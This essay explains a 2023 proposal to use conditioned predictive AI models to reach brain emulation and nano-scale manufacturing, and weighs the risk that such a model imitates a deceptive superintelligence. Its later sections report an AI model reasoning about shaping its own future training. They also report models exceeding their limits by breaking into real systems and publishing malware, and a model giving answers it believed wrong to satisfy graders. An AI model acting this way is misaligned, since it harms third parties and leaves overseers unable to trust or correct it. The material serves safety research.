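# Whole brain emulation and nano-scale manufacturing reached with predictive AI models, and what they would do for AI safety

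## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a computer model that behaves as that brain would. Nano-scale manufacturing means building products by precisely placing molecules or atoms. Nobody has emulated a human brain or built a general-purpose factory that works molecule by molecule. In January 2023, five AI safety researchers suggested that people might reach one of these technologies with a predictive model, an AI system that only estimates which observations are likely, given other observations, and pursues no goal in the world. They offered this as one of several ways to lower the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, though they were unsure how it would help.

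The suggestion comes from two sentences in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper of more than seventy pages by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton. Hubinger, the first author, began the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI risk, and had moved to the AI company Anthropic by the time the paper came out. He leads a team there that stress-tests the company's alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

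The authors claim that whole brain emulation could speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They also claim that nano-scale manufacturing could give whoever leads in AI more resources and computing hardware for building still more powerful predictive models. But neither technology provides a way to align a predictive model of arbitrary capability. The authors think they know how to do that only up to the human limit, the most that any person or group of people could achieve without AI.

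The last claim counts more against manufacturing than against emulation. More hardware makes a more capable predictive model possible, and nobody knows how to make a model safe once its capabilities pass the human limit, so the extra compute could bring the danger sooner. Faster alignment research would at least address that gap in knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues don't draw this distinction, though the objection comes right after the remark about compute in their sentence.

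The passage groups both technologies under "STEM AI", a proposal Hubinger had already described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A developer would train a system purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that it considers nothing else. Without a model of humans, the system should be much worse at tricking them. Hubinger thought it could still be very valuable, for example in nanotechnology, and that the gains might put its owner far enough ahead to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI.

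The drawback is that a system that cannot think about people cannot help align AI with them either. The new technology might then make advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be safe. Hubinger mentioned whole brain emulation as a possible way out, since it might assist alignment work, but called it "quite unclear" whether that was possible or would help. By 2023 his doubts had hardly changed, but the method had. The passage by Hubinger and colleagues takes its tasks from STEM AI, but they get useful output from a model by having it predict people, which STEM AI rules out for safety reasons.

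### Predicting what a camera will show

The 2023 paper takes its picture of a predictive model from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. In the thought experiment, a vault holding a diamond has a camera and many anti-theft devices that are too complicated for people to operate. A predictor receives the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The owners carry out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best.

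Footage can look fine even when the diamond is gone, because somebody has put a screen in front of the lens. This can happen even if the predictor's prediction of the footage is perfect. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to extract what the predictor has learned about the diamond itself. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that nobody has found one, and ask what a predictor of camera footage could still be used for if people don't let it choose their plans.

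They imagine the model as a network of hidden quantities, each representing some aspect of the world and linked to others by probabilities. Some of these quantities directly affect what the camera records, while others, such as the state of the wall it hangs on, never appear in the picture. The model infers the most likely hidden states from the footage so far and uses them to compute the most likely next frame, so it needs a model of the camera as well as of the world. They also assume that it chooses each output only as the best prediction at that moment, and never changes an early prediction to make later ones easier. A system that did so would be steering events, which would make it an agent, and they hope to avoid that.

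Developers build language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly by pre-training, in which they run a model over huge quantities of text and adjust it until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean the whole process by which events in the world become that text. Something happens, somebody writes about it, the writing goes online, and the developers' software collects it, filters it and cuts it into tokens. To continue a report of a football match well, a model needs some estimate of the match, the reporter and the newspaper, and not just of which words tend to follow which. The same principle applies to a model that also handles images and video, though its camera is wider.

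On this picture, such a model can only output things that could have entered its training data, so no prompt will extract the wiring of a brain that nobody has scanned. But a sufficiently good model might write a paper explaining how to scan that brain, and the 2023 suggestion relies on this sort of output.

Other researchers have since proposed AI that predicts and does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" whose only output is its best estimate of a conditional probability, meaning how likely one thing is given another. It differs from the 2023 proposal in how it would handle the missing diamond. Hubinger and colleagues accept a model that predicts only what the camera would show. Scientist AI is also meant to estimate the truth behind a statement, which it would treat as an unobserved cause of what people say.

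### Conditioning

Conditioning a predictive model means giving it an observation so that it predicts what else is likely to be true. Hubinger and colleagues use Hubinger's own life as an example. Suppose the model is told that he is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little other information about him, it may infer that he is going home to his family, and its further predictions will fit that explanation. If it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation fails, and it might instead infer an earthquake, which the user never mentioned and may not have thought of. Conditioning is both powerful and hard to control because one observation can change much of the predicted world.

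To use the model for research, a user can give it the observation that a scientist has started a project and ask what an observer would see a year later. To answer, the model has to estimate what the scientist did in the meantime. Users would usually supply the observation in a prompt. Under the proposal, fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples or against a reward, also counts as supplying an observation wherever it has the same effect.

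They tried a small version on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When they gave it a title promising a full solution to the AI alignment problem, it wrote, in effect, that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was an ARC technical report, it wrote that the report presented a full solution and described what it would cover. Each output was a first attempt, and OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model, so this is more an illustration than a test. It does show how the added words made a serious attempt more likely and changed the output to match.

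It also shows that users are limited to conditioning on observations rather than facts. They can ask for a document that claims to solve a problem, and can add good reviews and the names of reliable sources, but they cannot stipulate that the solution works.

Hubinger and colleagues give no prompt for either technology. By analogy with their other examples, a user might supply the opening of a paper in which a respected laboratory reports a working design for a molecular assembler, and have the model predict the rest. The result would be a document, so people would still have to build the machine and test whether it works. They would also have to consider whether the model was predicting the work of humans or of AIs, because the more impressive the achievement, the less likely it is that humans managed it alone. Hubinger and colleagues include among their open problems whether a model told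 that molecular nanotechnology exists would credit it to humans or to AIs.

### Alignment, leading actors and pivotal acts

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including in situations they cannot check. For predictive models, Hubinger and colleagues divide it into inner alignment, which means ending up with a system that only predicts, and outer alignment, which means choosing what it predicts so that the output is safe to use. In his late 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considered most current language models pretty well aligned. He still thought the problem was hard and unsolved because people could check those models by reading what they did, but would lose that check with systems smarter than themselves.

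A leading actor is the company, state or coalition that currently has the most capable AI. Hubinger and colleagues expect rivals to copy the type of model that worked for the leader, but not necessarily the leader's caution, since trying a risky prompt costs far less than training a model. They conclude that a leading actor would have to do something transformative with its predictive model quickly, before careless users elsewhere have one as good. This is a problem for both whole brain emulation and nano-scale manufacturing, because if a design takes ten years to turn into working machinery, the lead may be gone by then.

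A pivotal act is an action that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by a large and lasting amount. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who deliberately defined it narrowly as an action that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years. A later forum post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, says that most people picked the phrase up from context and never read the definition. Hubinger and colleagues use it for anything that substantially decreases the risk. They add that it is probably wrong to picture a single decisive act, and they expect the uses of predictive models to grow gradually as the models improve.

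How well the two technologies qualify depends on the definition. Under the loose definition, a leading actor that becomes much richer and spends some of the money on safety has arguably done enough. Under the strict one it has not, because it has only added to funding that many others also provide, and the basic situation is unchanged. A large team of emulated researchers, working far faster than anyone else on a problem that nobody else is close to solving, has a better claim to meeting the strict definition, provided that they solve it.

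### Two examples among many

Hubinger and colleagues define neither whole brain emulation nor nano-scale manufacturing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, as well as its outputs. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation.

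Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. By this standard, a model that predicts what a scientist would write is not an emulation of that scientist, however good the writing. This partly explains why someone with such a model would still want emulations. An emulation should be able to handle problems that the original person never wrote about, because it works for the same reasons as the original.

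In nano-scale manufacturing, machines build products by controlled placement of molecules or atoms. It has a weak and a strong form. In the strong form, the machines can also make more machines like themselves, so manufacturing capacity multiplies. The passage's claim about resources and compute is most plausible for the strong form, since making small amounts of an exotic material would hardly change who leads in AI.

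The paper says little about these technologies because its subject is how to condition a predictive model safely, whatever the task. Its running example is alignment research, which the authors chose because they think it contains the hard parts. They expect the same problems and techniques to apply to any equally hard task. Emulation and manufacturing appear in an explicitly non-exhaustive list of uses, alongside producing early warnings of dangerous AI and making money. The paper also briefly suggests that a user might condition on a world in which all the major AI labs are pursuing whole brain emulation, so that any advanced AI the model predicts is more likely to be safe.

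The passage contains no estimate of how hard either technology would be to build, how long it would take, or how much a predictive model would shorten the work. It also contains no argument that the technologies would fail to reduce the risk. It describes what one would do with them as "somewhat unclear" and moves on to the next item.

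## What can a predictive model safely be asked for?

Users of a predictive model can fairly safely ask for things that people were likely to write anyway. The danger grows as the requested work becomes less likely to be produced, and nobody is likely to publish a working human brain emulation or a design for a molecular factory soon. Hubinger and colleagues discuss many ways to make such requests less dangerous, but none removes the danger, and how far they reduce it depends on probabilities that nobody has measured.

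### Simulation risk

A predictive model asked for a document predicts what its likely author would write. If a user asks for something that humans would be unlikely to achieve, the most likely author may be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. A good model given a report of an exceptionally strong game would have attributed it to exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly to a computer in 2022. They saw a hint of this when a version of GPT-3.5 wrote a short article on the future of AI and, when asked for the author's name at the end, gave "an AI writer". OpenAI had fine-tuned that version, though, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

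Simulation risk is the risk that a predictive model, asked for something unlikely, outputs its best guess at what a malign superintelligence would write. Some AI authors would be harmless, but a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would deceive or harm them for its own ends. It might expect people elsewhere to query predictive models about worlds like its own, and might publish research designed to mislead them.

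This matters even if the model is not superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. The training data doesn't have to contain any writing by a malign superintelligence either, as long as the model gives some probability to one existing.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the risk. Let *q* be the model's probability that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake any observation. Let *p* be the probability of the requested observation if no such AI exists. The chance that the output comes from the malign source is then

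*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*)

If *q* is 0.001, this is about 1% when *p* is 0.1, 50% when *p* is 0.001 and 99% when *p* is 0.00001. The same reasoning appears in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post by Lucassen and colleagues, where conditioning on an event of probability *p* multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/*p*.

The 50% case marks a lower limit on how likely the observation can be. If an observation is less likely than the malign AI was to begin with, the AI becomes the better explanation. Users cannot get around this limit by describing a world without AI, because they can supply only observations, and a capable enough AI could fake those too.

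The formula is pessimistic in assuming that the AI would know exactly what users will ask for and would always manage to fake it, which Hubinger and colleagues consider not fully true. If it succeeded only one time in ten, the chance of a malign source would fall from 50% to about 9%. But 0.001 may be far too low for *q*. Uncertainty about what rival laboratories have built could raise it a lot by the time anyone has such a capable model. With *q* at 0.1, even the answer to a request that people would fulfil one time in ten has a 53% chance of coming from a malign source.

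Lucassen and colleagues nevertheless think some simulation risk is worth taking. If a research project has a 10% chance of success in reality and *q* is 0.001, a user who conditions on its success has about a 99% chance of getting the work of successful humans. That makes predicting the project much better than attempting it.

This argument works better for alignment research than for emulation or manufacturing. Lucassen and colleagues assume that failing to solve alignment in time would be a disaster, and that a genuine solution would be enough to avert it. Neither assumption holds for a nanofactory, a machine that would make products by placing molecules, because disaster could be avoided without the design and could still happen with it. If a genuine design raised the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 50% to 60%, asking for it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a malign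 source were below about 17%.

### A design next year, or in fifty years

An earlier post by Adam Jermyn, *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, describes two ways a user could accidentally get a malign source. One is to ask for something very unlikely in the near future, such as a perfect solution to alignment next year. The other is to ask about the distant future, when somebody may already have built a deceptive AI. Asking about a later date makes human success more likely, but it also gives such an AI more time to appear.

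Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding a condition that would slow AI progress, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, a steep rise in the price of computing, or a nuclear war that some researchers survive. Any such event will do if it is reasonably likely by the model's estimate, even if nobody would want it to happen.

The table applies this to a nanofactory design, using inputs invented for illustration. In it, *q* is 0.001, and humans have a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing a working design next year and a 1 in 5 chance within fifty years if no malign superintelligence appears first. The yearly chance of one appearing is normally 1%, but falls to 0.1% after a collapse of chip-making, which has a 1 in 50 chance of happening. The table assumes that any malign superintelligence that appears is certain to fake the design.

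| Requested observation | Chance that a malign AI appears during the period | Chance that the output has a malign source |
|---|---|---|
| Design published next year | 1% | Over 99% |
| Design published within fifty years, chip-making continues | 39% | 77% |
| Design published within fifty years, after chip-making collapses | 5% | 34% |

The collapse more than halves the risk of the fifty-year request, to 34%, but that is still twice the 17% that would make the request worthwhile in the earlier example. Even if the collapse were certain, the risk would be about 21%, still above that threshold, and nearly all of it would come from AI that appears during the fifty years.

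Asking the model to predict a world where chip-making has collapsed works less well for emulation than for manufacturing, because running an emulation takes a lot of computing hardware. Researchers in that world might publish better ways to slice and image a brain, but they would struggle to show that an emulation works. The collapse makes the request safer, but it also makes success less likely, which raises the risk again.

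Jermyn prefers a milder condition, a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. Such a ban is quite plausible as policy and would set chip production back a few years while companies built new factories. He also considers larger changes, such as a new religion that values only human work. In that case the slowdown in AI has to come first, because a sudden and unlikely shift in human values would look like the work of a hidden AI.

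The safety of a condition depends on the probability the model assigns to it, which may differ from the user's estimate. A user may consider a nuclear war fairly likely, while a model that predicts international politics better gives it almost no chance. Conditioning on the war would then be dangerous without the user realising. When the request concerns the future, the user can first ask the model how likely the event is. This check is much harder when the request imagines a different present, because the model already has evidence that the event didn't happen.

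A model asked about a date fifty years ahead may not predict the future at all. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 to judge whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and they concluded only weakly that the model treats text about the future as fiction. Molecular factories have a long history in science fiction, so a user who asks about them could easily get a story instead of a forecast. It might help to train the model on data in date order, or to label every training document with its date and web address so that users can specify both.

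Specifying good reviews and reliable sources makes the model less likely to predict a hoax or a story, but not every added detail helps. Lucassen and colleagues advise users to choose the broadest condition that would be enough, since each unnecessary detail makes the described situation less likely. Adding good reviews would lower that likelihood only slightly, because a real design would probably get them anyway, but naming the laboratory and the method would lower it more.

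A user could also lower *q* by using a model whose training data ends before advanced AI became likely. If *q* fell to one in a million, a request with *p* at 0.001 would have only a 0.1% chance of a malign source. The model would be less capable, though, because it would have less data overall and none of the latest neuroscience or chemistry. If developers include recent data and users then ask about an altered past, the model may treat the alteration as fiction or as a sign of manipulation.

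#### Laboratories that pursue emulation

Unlike conditions that try to exclude AI, the condition that all the major laboratories are pursuing whole brain emulation gives the model another explanation for superhuman work. If the model then attributes an impressive result to something more than human, it may predict an emulated person rather than a malign superintelligence.

Hubinger and colleagues raise two objections to their own suggestion. Users would need a good idea of which approach is safe, and if they had one, they could build that system instead. The reply to the second objection is that a prompt can describe more cooperation and more careful testing than the real world is likely to have. But describing unlikely conditions adds risk. If the model gave the laboratories' change of course a 1 in 100 chance, that condition alone would carry a 9% risk with *q* at 0.001. Hubinger and colleagues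 therefore favour the suggestion mainly as a backstop.

For someone who wants an emulation design, the condition has a further advantage that they don't mention. A world in which rich laboratories work on emulation is more likely to produce papers on how to do it. This would partly offset the drawback of adding the condition, but it would not help someone who wants a nanofactory design.

### Getting more research time

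Since long forecasts are dangerous, a user might try to assemble fifty years of research from short ones. The model would predict five years of work, and the user would then tell it that this work exists today and ask for the next five years. Jermyn rejects this because progress that may be quite likely over five years is very unlikely overnight, so its sudden appearance almost guarantees that a powerful AI is involved. After enough rounds, the model might correctly infer that a predictive model wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues consider that dangerous too, since it might not infer that the predictive model was safe.

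People can still read an answer and use it to choose their next question. Problems arise when they present it to the model as something that already exists in the world. Separately, a model that predicts the effects of its own outputs can make self-fulfilling predictions.

The alternative is to divide the problem and run many short predictions side by side. If each run has an independent 1% chance of a malign source, a hundred runs will produce one malign output on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. Large research programmes could need many more runs.

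The risk grows more slowly if the runs are alike. If the model is confident about whether malign AI exists in the worlds it predicts, and only the users are unsure, the runs tend to be all safe or all unsafe, so further runs add little risk. Users could also compare similar runs and go with the majority, but this works only if a single malign output does no harm before they discard it.

Parallel runs help most where the work divides easily. In brain emulation, separate groups can work on tissue preparation, microscopy, models of single cells and the tracing of neurons in images. Nano-scale manufacturing also has separable parts, but designing the first self-copying machine may depend on a long chain of results, each building on the one before, and parallel runs cannot shorten that chain.

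### Do the technologies lie under the human limit?

Hubinger and colleagues define the human limit as what highly capable people could produce without AI, under perfect conditions, in a reasonable period such as five years. They hope that careful conditioning can extend the safe range from what a typical person would produce up to this limit. If a request is clearly beyond it, the model will almost certainly predict what an AI would write.

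They also advise users never to ask for more than the model can do. An overambitious request raises the chance of a malign source even if the model is too weak to produce a better answer. A user could order requests from likely to unlikely, measure the quality of each output in turn, and stop when it no longer improves. This is difficult for engineering designs because somebody has to build them to find out how good they are. Experiments finished after the model's training data ends might provide an easier test, because users could compare the model's predictions with the real results.

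Whole brain emulation is probably within the limit if people have enough time. Brains are physical objects that people can cut up and image, and no known step clearly requires more than human intelligence. It is much less certain that people could do it in five years, because much of the work is building and running equipment, which takes time however clever the researchers are. Emulating a small animal's brain is more likely to fall within a five-year limit than emulating a human's.

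It is less clear whether the strong form of nano-scale manufacturing, a general-purpose factory that can make almost any product to order, is physically possible. Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that such a factory could work. If it is impossible, no honest and accurate paper could describe a working one, and a user who conditioned the model on its existence would get fiction, an error or a deception. This danger is smaller with emulation, since existing brains show that a physical system can do what a brain does.

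A technology can also be under the limit and still be unsafe to ask for. Perhaps a thousand excellent scientists with unlimited money could emulate a human brain in five years. We can infer little about *p* from this, because *p* also depends on whether anyone would assemble and fund such a group. The user can describe the group in the prompt, but the model will account for how unlikely it is.

Smaller requests therefore look more promising than asking for a complete design. Jermyn proposes asking for five years of ordinary research in which researchers spend more time on the topics that matter most. A user can also ask what those researchers wish they had done differently. For emulation, the answer might reveal that a popular imaging method is a dead end, and the request would not require anything very surprising to happen.

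### What a written design leaves undone

Users can take only text out of a predicted world. Lucassen and colleagues point out that this excludes political victories and skills that researchers cannot put into words. Laboratory technique is often such a skill, so people who follow an excellent paper may still need years of practice. Lucassen and colleagues suggest an instruction manual or a long interview with a great researcher as partial substitutes for these skills.

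A predictive model also cannot run a laboratory experiment, which is a bigger gap. It can predict the results section of a paper, but the numbers are estimates based on what it learned in training. If existing data doesn't settle how a molecular tool behaves on a surface, the prediction is a guess that may appear in the paper as a measurement. Prompting for a successful paper makes this worse, because it selects for predicted measurements that support the design.

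People would therefore have to alternate between predictions and experiments. A model might propose ten scanning methods, engineers would try them, and the next round would start from real results. This avoids the problem with feeding predictions back in, because the new observations are true. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that when people act on a model's advice in surprising ways, later models may assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI being involved, and users can then safely make fewer unlikely requests. They recommend a few actions with broad effects over many with narrow ones.

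The remaining work for emulation includes scanning the brain. For nano-scale manufacturing, someone has to build the first machine without molecular factories. Building a design is also a poor way to find out whether it came from a malign source. A self-copying machine with a hidden flaw could do its damage during the test, and an altered emulation might behave normally until it had some influence.

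### Answers without a predicted author

Hubinger and colleagues consider accepting any output that a computer can check, such as a formal proof, regardless of its source. They are pessimistic because hardly anything people want from a powerful AI can be checked this way, and the checking software may have weaknesses. A proof might show that a structure is stable according to a set of equations, but not that the equations describe the real material well enough, or that an emulation preserves everything that matters about a person.

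STEM AI, Hubinger's 2020 proposal, avoids predicted authors because the system works only on abstract technical problems. For example, it would search for a molecule with certain properties, not for the paper announcing it. This restriction should remove most simulation risk as defined here, but it would not by itself make the system safe. Hubinger expected the most capable systems of this kind to develop goals that conflict with human interests unless training prevented it. He also noted that a system confined to science could create another system without that restriction.

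A rule against modelling humans suits nano-scale manufacturing better than whole brain emulation. Much of nano-scale manufacturing involves questions about structures and forces, which developers can ask without mentioning people. The same is true of parts of emulation, such as building better microscopes. But the finished emulation is a model of a human being, and checking it means comparing its behaviour with that person's. A system that must not model humans could therefore help build the scanner but not the emulation. Training a predictive model on scientific papers doesn't offer the same protection as this rule, because the model learns to predict what the people who write the papers would say.

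Scientist AI, which estimates whether statements are true, keeps human writing in its training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording most of these texts as claims that somebody made at a certain time and place. A paper announcing a nanofactory would then be evidence that its writers claimed success, and the user could ask separately how likely the machine is to work. The user would not have to condition the predictor on an unlikely publication. Other software around the predictor would supply the candidate designs and block answers that the predictor rates as too likely to cause harm.

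Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. They state what converting texts into claims must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. Their result also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, or harm by people who misuse honest answers. Data is scarcest for machines unlike any that exist, so an honest predictor might have to give a probability near 50% that a new molecular assembler would work until somebody tried it.

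## Are today's AI models predictive models in this sense?

Today's leading models are only partly predictive models. Developers still start by training a network to predict text, and the resulting base model fits the 2023 picture fairly well. They then use largely reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. The model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends on whether the attempt worked, so accurately predicting what a person would have written does not add to the score.

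This later stage, known as post-training, now accounts for much of the difference between one model and the next. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes new software for practising agent tasks on a massive scale. GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. According to *实测GLM-5.3*, a test report on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai applied its earlier method to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces.

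A leading actor would own both the base model and the agent trained from it. It could use only the base model for prediction, but it would then lose whatever the agent had learned in that further training.

### What a language model might be

Hubinger and colleagues treated it as an open question whether language models are predictive models. They listed nine possibilities and judged four unlikely in very capable systems. A loose collection of rules of thumb could not predict people who plan. A model of which tokens follow which, or of one author at a time, would miss the surroundings that shape what people write. A system that pursued a stand-in for prediction, such as good grammar, would eventually do worse than one that pursued prediction itself.

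The first of the five remaining possibilities is the predictive model, which has a fixed representation of the physical process that collects its data. The second is a "general inductor", which allows for any process that could have generated the data, including a simulation run by someone else. The other three are agents. One tries to minimise its error on each prediction, one tries to be accurate over the long run, and one pursues an unrelated goal and predicts well only to get through training. All five could produce much the same text during training, so Hubinger and colleagues expected that people would have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

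Hubinger and colleagues' own experiments were small. When they had GPT-3.5 judge whether newspaper articles were authentic, it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to a year without midterms, and one about snow in New York in July. When asked to write an article from the future, it tended to use "today" for the present. They had originally included a demonstration that relied on a future date, but removed it when these tests made them doubt that the effect was real. A model that misses such easy clues is a poor predictor of newspapers, or at least was not using what it had learned about them. These results are little evidence about today's models, which are nearly four years newer.

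### When fine-tuning counts as conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues were less sure about models fine-tuned on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", such a model is still a predictor, and the ratings act like an observation in a prompt. They called this plausible but uncertain.

The best argument for it is a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues, which they cite. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its base model. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the probability of an output *x* becomes

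new probability of *x* ∝ old probability of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

where *r*(*x*) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer once in a thousand tries, and this answer earns 7β more reward than any other. The trained model will give it about half the time. As β shrinks towards zero, only the highest-scoring answers survive.

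In practice, training stops before it reaches that balance. Fine-tuned models often give one kind of answer where the formula would give several, which suggests that they may depart from it in other ways. Hubinger and colleagues also describe two ways in which training could turn a predictor into an agent. A base model needs some mechanism for planning in order to predict people, and training could keep that mechanism while discarding the prediction around it. Training could also produce an agent because storing a goal and working out what the graders want may be simpler than storing a complicated description of the person to be predicted.

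Even if the hypothesis is true, users may not know what the model is conditioning on. Training could reward a model equally for conditioning on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Neither would suit someone who wants the work of human neuroscientists or chemists, because in both cases the model is predicting an AI.

### Evidence that prediction survives post-training

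Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, defend a version of the predictive view in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then talk to something like a character in a story.

The account explains some otherwise odd results. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to use archaic bird names found that it also said the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Training on insecure computer code made models express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if the model is inferring what sort of writer would produce such text. The bird result is close to a textbook case of conditioning, since a narrow observation changed the whole world that the model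 was predicting.

There is also evidence from inside the models. When researchers break a network's activity into recognisable features, most features carry over from the base model to the finished one. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% were new. Without the usual conversation formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 may not behave like an assistant. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as though the request were part of a programmer's file.

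In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report the most direct experiment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

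| Training text | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is what we would expect from a predictor, because when told that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what AI assistants do, using its training text as evidence. The result is much stronger for the good examples than for the bad ones, which had no effect on unfamiliar scenarios. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which this simple explanation doesn't account for. Tice and colleagues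 post-trained the models only on example conversations and ranked pairs of answers, so their result doesn't show that the effect survives long reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

### Evidence of something more than prediction

Marks and colleagues themselves reject the idea that a finished model is purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, and had the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. When heads meant an easy probability question and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50%. Accurate prediction of a coin flip would not produce this bias. The experiment doesn't show whether the Assistant's traits are affecting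 how the model writes other characters or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

A case from October 2026 is harder to reconcile with the view that today's models are predictive. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research report that, in transcripts of standard tests, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would change future models through training, though nothing in the tests mentioned training. The goals it reasoned about protecting seemed to be ones it thought its developers intended, but a model with bad goals could protect those in the same way. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI observed such reasoning in one of its own models by the end of reinforcement learning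 aimed at capabilities. It was elaborate enough that staff found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

A defender of the predictive view can reply that the internet has many discussions of AIs that resist training, and that GLM-5.3 may just be predicting what such an AI would do. Giving its base model the same transcripts would help to test this. Even if the reply is right, it does little to help the emulation and manufacturing proposal, because careful conditioning is supposed to avoid output from a predicted AI that cares about its own future.

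Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents gives the fullest account of what such training can produce. In four incidents, Claude models on hacking exercises got into other organisations' real computer systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

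Mythos 5 wrote throughout the incident that it was in a simulation. Separate copies that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding events were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. When investigators reran the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous. The task seems to have distorted how the model read the evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no sign of concealment or of any goal beyond the exercise.

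Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Mild forms of it appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late, so reinforcement learning was not steadily rewarding them. But what developers reward does affect how models behave. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting boundaries scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulation of a different attack, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat its graders carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models never did.

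In one example from the training records, Mythos 5 worked out that the answer to a question was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the answer key probably listed 6. Guesses of this kind made up 15.5% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning. A model predicting what a careful chemist would write would have given 7. This example matters more for scientific uses than the break-ins do, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders might give a user the molecular design that looks most convincing, even if its own reasoning showed that it expected the design to fail.

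### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that the proof-checking program Lean had verified a proof, and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes Anthropic's separate refutation, in which an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The following month, both companies released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reports that this question had been open since the late 1970s.

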